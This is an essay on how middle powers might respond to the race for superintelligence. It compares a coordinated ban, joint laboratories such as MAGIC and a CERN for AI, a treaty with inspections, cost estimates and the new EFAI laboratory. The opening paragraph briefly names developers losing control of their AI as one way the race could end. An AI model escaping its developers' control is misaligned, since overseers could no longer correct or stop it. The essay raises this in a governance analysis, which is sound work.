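Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI want middle powers to use their combined influence to stop superintelligence, not to get a share of it. In papers published in 2025, they model a race in which AI does more and more of the research behind the next AI, so small leads grow. Middle powers start too far behind to win such a race, and none is strong enough alone to make the superpowers stop. The race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates everybody, a losing superpower attacks before it is too late, or the developers lose control of their AI. Even a middle power that backed the winner would have to hope the winner respected its independence.

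Conjecture and ControlAI therefore propose that middle powers agree to ban dangerous AI research at home, check one another's compliance, and put economic pressure on countries outside the agreement until the United States and China join. Abecassis and colleagues also fear that the two leading states will leave everyone else powerless, but conclude that middle powers should build frontier AI together. They disagree mainly about whether a latecomer can catch up. The joint laboratory will probably fail if AI-run research makes leads grow. It has a better chance if rivals keep catching up within months, which would also weaken the case for giving up on competition.

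The United States might refuse to join. Davidson notes that a country that thinks the risk of misalignment is low would give up a lot by pausing, and that a pause would only delay superintelligence. The US could also try to divide the coalition by offering individual members access to its models. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration already prefers deals with one country at a time, and G7 governments have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would limit access to the most advanced AI to certain countries. A government that expected to get access would have less reason to join an agreement against building the technology.

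## International consortia as an alternative: CERN for AI and MAGIC

European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some would compete with commercial developers, some would test other developers' models, and others would mainly give European researchers more compute.

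The designs affect the race differently because they would leave the world with different numbers of frontier developers:

| Design | Effect on the number of frontier developers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive world laboratory (MAGIC) | Leaves only one | A worldwide ban that the United States and China both accept |
| US-led coalition of democracies | Could merge the Western developers but leaves China's | American willingness to share control |
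| Joint laboratory that tries to catch up | Adds one if it succeeds | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and American chips |
| Joint safety research centre | No change | Access to other developers' models |

### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

The most sweeping design is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023. Member governments would enforce a global moratorium on advanced AI development, exempting a single institution that they would fund together. The institution would put safety first, work under tight security and share the benefits fairly among its members. Companies could still make narrow AI systems, which are built for one kind of task. MAGIC's proposers deliberately set aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and what laws they would need to enforce it.

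Exclusivity would remove the rivals that push a leading developer to cut corners, so MAGIC could spend a year investigating a worrying test result without being overtaken. Having one project instead of several would also mean fewer chances of a catastrophe, but it would not make AI easier to align. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence would still put the risk very high, and would consider an exempt laboratory about as dangerous as a company doing the same work.

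The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty avoids this problem by focusing on the halt. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to check compliance, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

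Middle powers might accept MAGIC more readily than this treaty, because it offers them a share of the benefits in return for giving up their own projects. However, the promise of benefits might also lead members that wanted new medicines or faster growth to push the laboratory to hurry, even without a competitor. A government could also leave the consortium and take home engineers who had learned to build the world's most advanced models.

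MAGIC would also have a monopoly, so Forethought's worries about a merged Western project apply to it. Its member governments could watch one another, but only if they all had real access to the work. The United States and China would supply most of the chips and probably expect most of the control.

Forethought has also outlined an international AGI project led by the United States with other democracies. This coalition would need far fewer governments to agree than MAGIC would. If it absorbed the American companies, it could end the race among them and give allies some say over the result. But China's developers would stay outside and would probably speed up, as Forethought expects. The coalition would therefore do more to reduce allies' dependence on the United States than to ease the race with China.

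### A joint laboratory that tries to catch up

Most European supporters of a CERN for AI want middle powers to build advanced models together. Whether this would make the race worse depends on what those countries would otherwise do.

If the member countries would otherwise build nothing, a successful joint laboratory adds a competitor. It removes three if four members would each have reached the frontier alone. Most likely, the members would otherwise run separate national projects that never get close to the frontier, in which case pooling has mixed effects. In the race model, with rivals as hostile as possible, a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a runner-up with 0.6 give a safety level of 0.3, and four national projects at 0.2 don't change it. If the four merged and reached 0.7, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2. But merging would also make an agreement easier to negotiate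 and check. With the United States, China and four separate projects, there are 15 pairs of governments that might want to inspect each other, while with the two superpowers and one joint project there are three.

These comparisons assume that the joint laboratory replaces national projects. Under the plan from Abecassis and colleagues, national AI companies could leave the costly basic models to the partnership and concentrate on adapting them and building products. But a company such as Mistral might prefer to keep its own models, and a government that had already paid for a national champion might want to keep it as well as join the partnership.

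The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues describe would have a few core research sites, rather than one per member, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in return. Governments would oversee the partnership, but appointed leaders would run it, because projects that need every member's consent tend to move slowly. It would fund many small experiments and a few very large training runs. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, which matters for safety because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

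Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership could reach the frontier by pooling computing power and talent. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, whom the partnership would have to recruit. Abecassis and colleagues think an ethical mission and good salaries would bring many of them home.

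They also expect the mission to improve safety elsewhere, because companies competing for the same researchers would have to behave more responsibly. This could happen, but the plan also creates pressure to hurry. It calls for rapid decisions and warns that the chance to catch up is closing. Having no shareholders would ease that pressure only if governments were more patient than investors. A laboratory that has promised governments a frontier model soon will find it hard to announce a six-month delay for safety tests.

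The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that its proposed CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over three years. That is roughly €10–12 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter. A laboratory with this budget would need a much more efficient method than its rivals to keep up.

### What a serious attempt might cost

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, priced an attempt that copies what already works at the American companies. He wrote it in June, just after the US order against Fable 5, and arrived at about $500 billion over four years:

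| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions supportive | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up at US companies | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' existing AI industry | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
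| Electricity, power generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Paying for foreign AI coding agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that he is not an expert on data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of their rough size. The compute estimate looks high but not absurd. He expects the chips to need 5–6 gigawatts, which would cost $190–228 billion at Epoch AI's price for a typical data centre. He adds a premium because the project would have little experience building data centres and would be buying in a crowded market.

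The European Union, Canada and Australia would start the project. Leicht would like the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea to join but doubts they would reliably do so, partly because they depend on the United States for security. The United States could also tempt individual members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls. To discourage this, members would commit most of their funding in advance and lose it if they left. A company-like organisation with powerful founders would do the research, while a senior "czar" from each country handled relations with that country's government.

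The project would still need American chips. If the US government blocked them, the coalition would threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and raw materials that Nvidia's suppliers need, hoping Nvidia would then lobby for the project. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up leverage that could otherwise help middle powers secure access to American models.

If everything went well, the project might release a frontier model within about two years of launch. That would make it the kind of new entrant that worries safety researchers. It would hire most of its engineers from leading American companies, partly for the methods they would bring. Leicht describes this as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and it would deliberately shrink the leaders' advantage. The project would also have to produce results before voters and governments lost interest. The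 budget has no separate item for safety research, although some of the roughly 3,000 staff could do it.

Leicht rejects cheaper versions. He argues that if Washington cut off access to frontier models, a fast follower would be of little use because it could no longer study the best models or train on their outputs, and that if Washington kept selling access, buying it would be cheaper than building a follower. His argument leaves out cases in between, such as temporary interruptions. During the June suspension, a European model a few months behind the frontier could have been a useful backup for many customers, and the next interruption might last longer.

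He doesn't expect governments to pay for the full version either. He presents the essay as both a plan and an explanation of why the plan is unrealistic, and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He still thinks that access deals, investment and wide use of American AI are the best option for now. His estimate is therefore mainly useful for judging other proposals. If it is even roughly right, a laboratory with a tenth of the money will probably not reach the frontier by using the leaders' methods.

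### Safety research, red lines and inspection

Governments could instead share a centre that studies and tests AI without trying to build the best models. It would not add a frontier developer, and its results could help every company. Its weak point is that, without legal powers, companies could refuse to give it early models, as Anthropic did with the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of its research might also help companies build more capable systems, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

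Some safety advocates argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They expected the version that governments might actually fund, a catch-up laboratory, to be two or three generations behind and to do little for safety. They thought a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help most, but that the chief executives would never agree to merge. They considered a safety centre too weak because they believed the main shortage was of enforcement and political will rather than research.

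Advocates want an international treaty first, with "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both called for something like the IAEA, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement. Advocates also point out that the European Union passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, then set up an office to work out the details.

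In the nuclear case, however, the inspectorate came first. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and the treaty later gave the agency much broader inspection duties. An AI inspectorate could likewise start with voluntary visits, training inspectors and testing its methods while governments argued over the red lines.

A treaty with red lines would still need the United States and China, as MAGIC would, but it would require less of them. Companies could stay separate and keep their secrets from one another, as long as inspectors could check that nobody was doing the prohibited work. Governments could also agree to ban one dangerous activity without deciding who should own superintelligence. A joint laboratory does not rule out such a treaty, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that a laboratory would give middle powers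 more influence over international rules. But the two plans compete for ministers' attention, and a government that has just paid for a laboratory may want the red lines drawn well beyond what it plans to build.

### The European Future AI Lab

On 2 December 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing so far to a CERN for AI with government money and a start date. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it, working with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

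Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, and that its purpose is frontier AI research that reduces Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, on top of the public computing time. The private commitments average €160 million a year, in the same range as MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending on research compute.

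The public share of the computing is also modest. An automated French news digest, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), puts it at 100 million chip-hours a year. Supplying that would take about 11,400 chips running day and night, which is fewer than half the number in Jupiter and about 1/260 of the number in Leicht's plan.

With these resources, the laboratory can't copy the leaders' methods at their scale, and its founders do not seem to intend to. Le Fil IA reports that it will do open research on new designs, including "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists similar priorities, along with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), for the European Frontier AI initiative, which was probably an earlier version of the same project.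 Six months before the launch, Leicht complained that the European Commission had watered down its frontier AI initiative until it was no longer ambitious. He thinks a new approach is possible but unlikely, and that an American company with far more compute would have a better chance of finding it.

For now, EFAI is too small to put much pressure on American or Chinese developers, but the politics around it are more competitive. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that President Macron said of Europe's AI efforts that "we can win this race" at the close of a Paris conference that week. Governments that think this way may give the laboratory more money if its early results are good.

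A scientific breakthrough could affect the race sooner than a bigger budget would. If the laboratory found a much better way to build AI and published it, American and Chinese companies could apply it at once on far larger computers. Europe would have sped up frontier AI development without gaining control of it. Keeping the method secret would give Europe more influence, but it would turn an open research centre into another competitor. Open safety research poses less of this problem, because rivals that copied it would also become safer.
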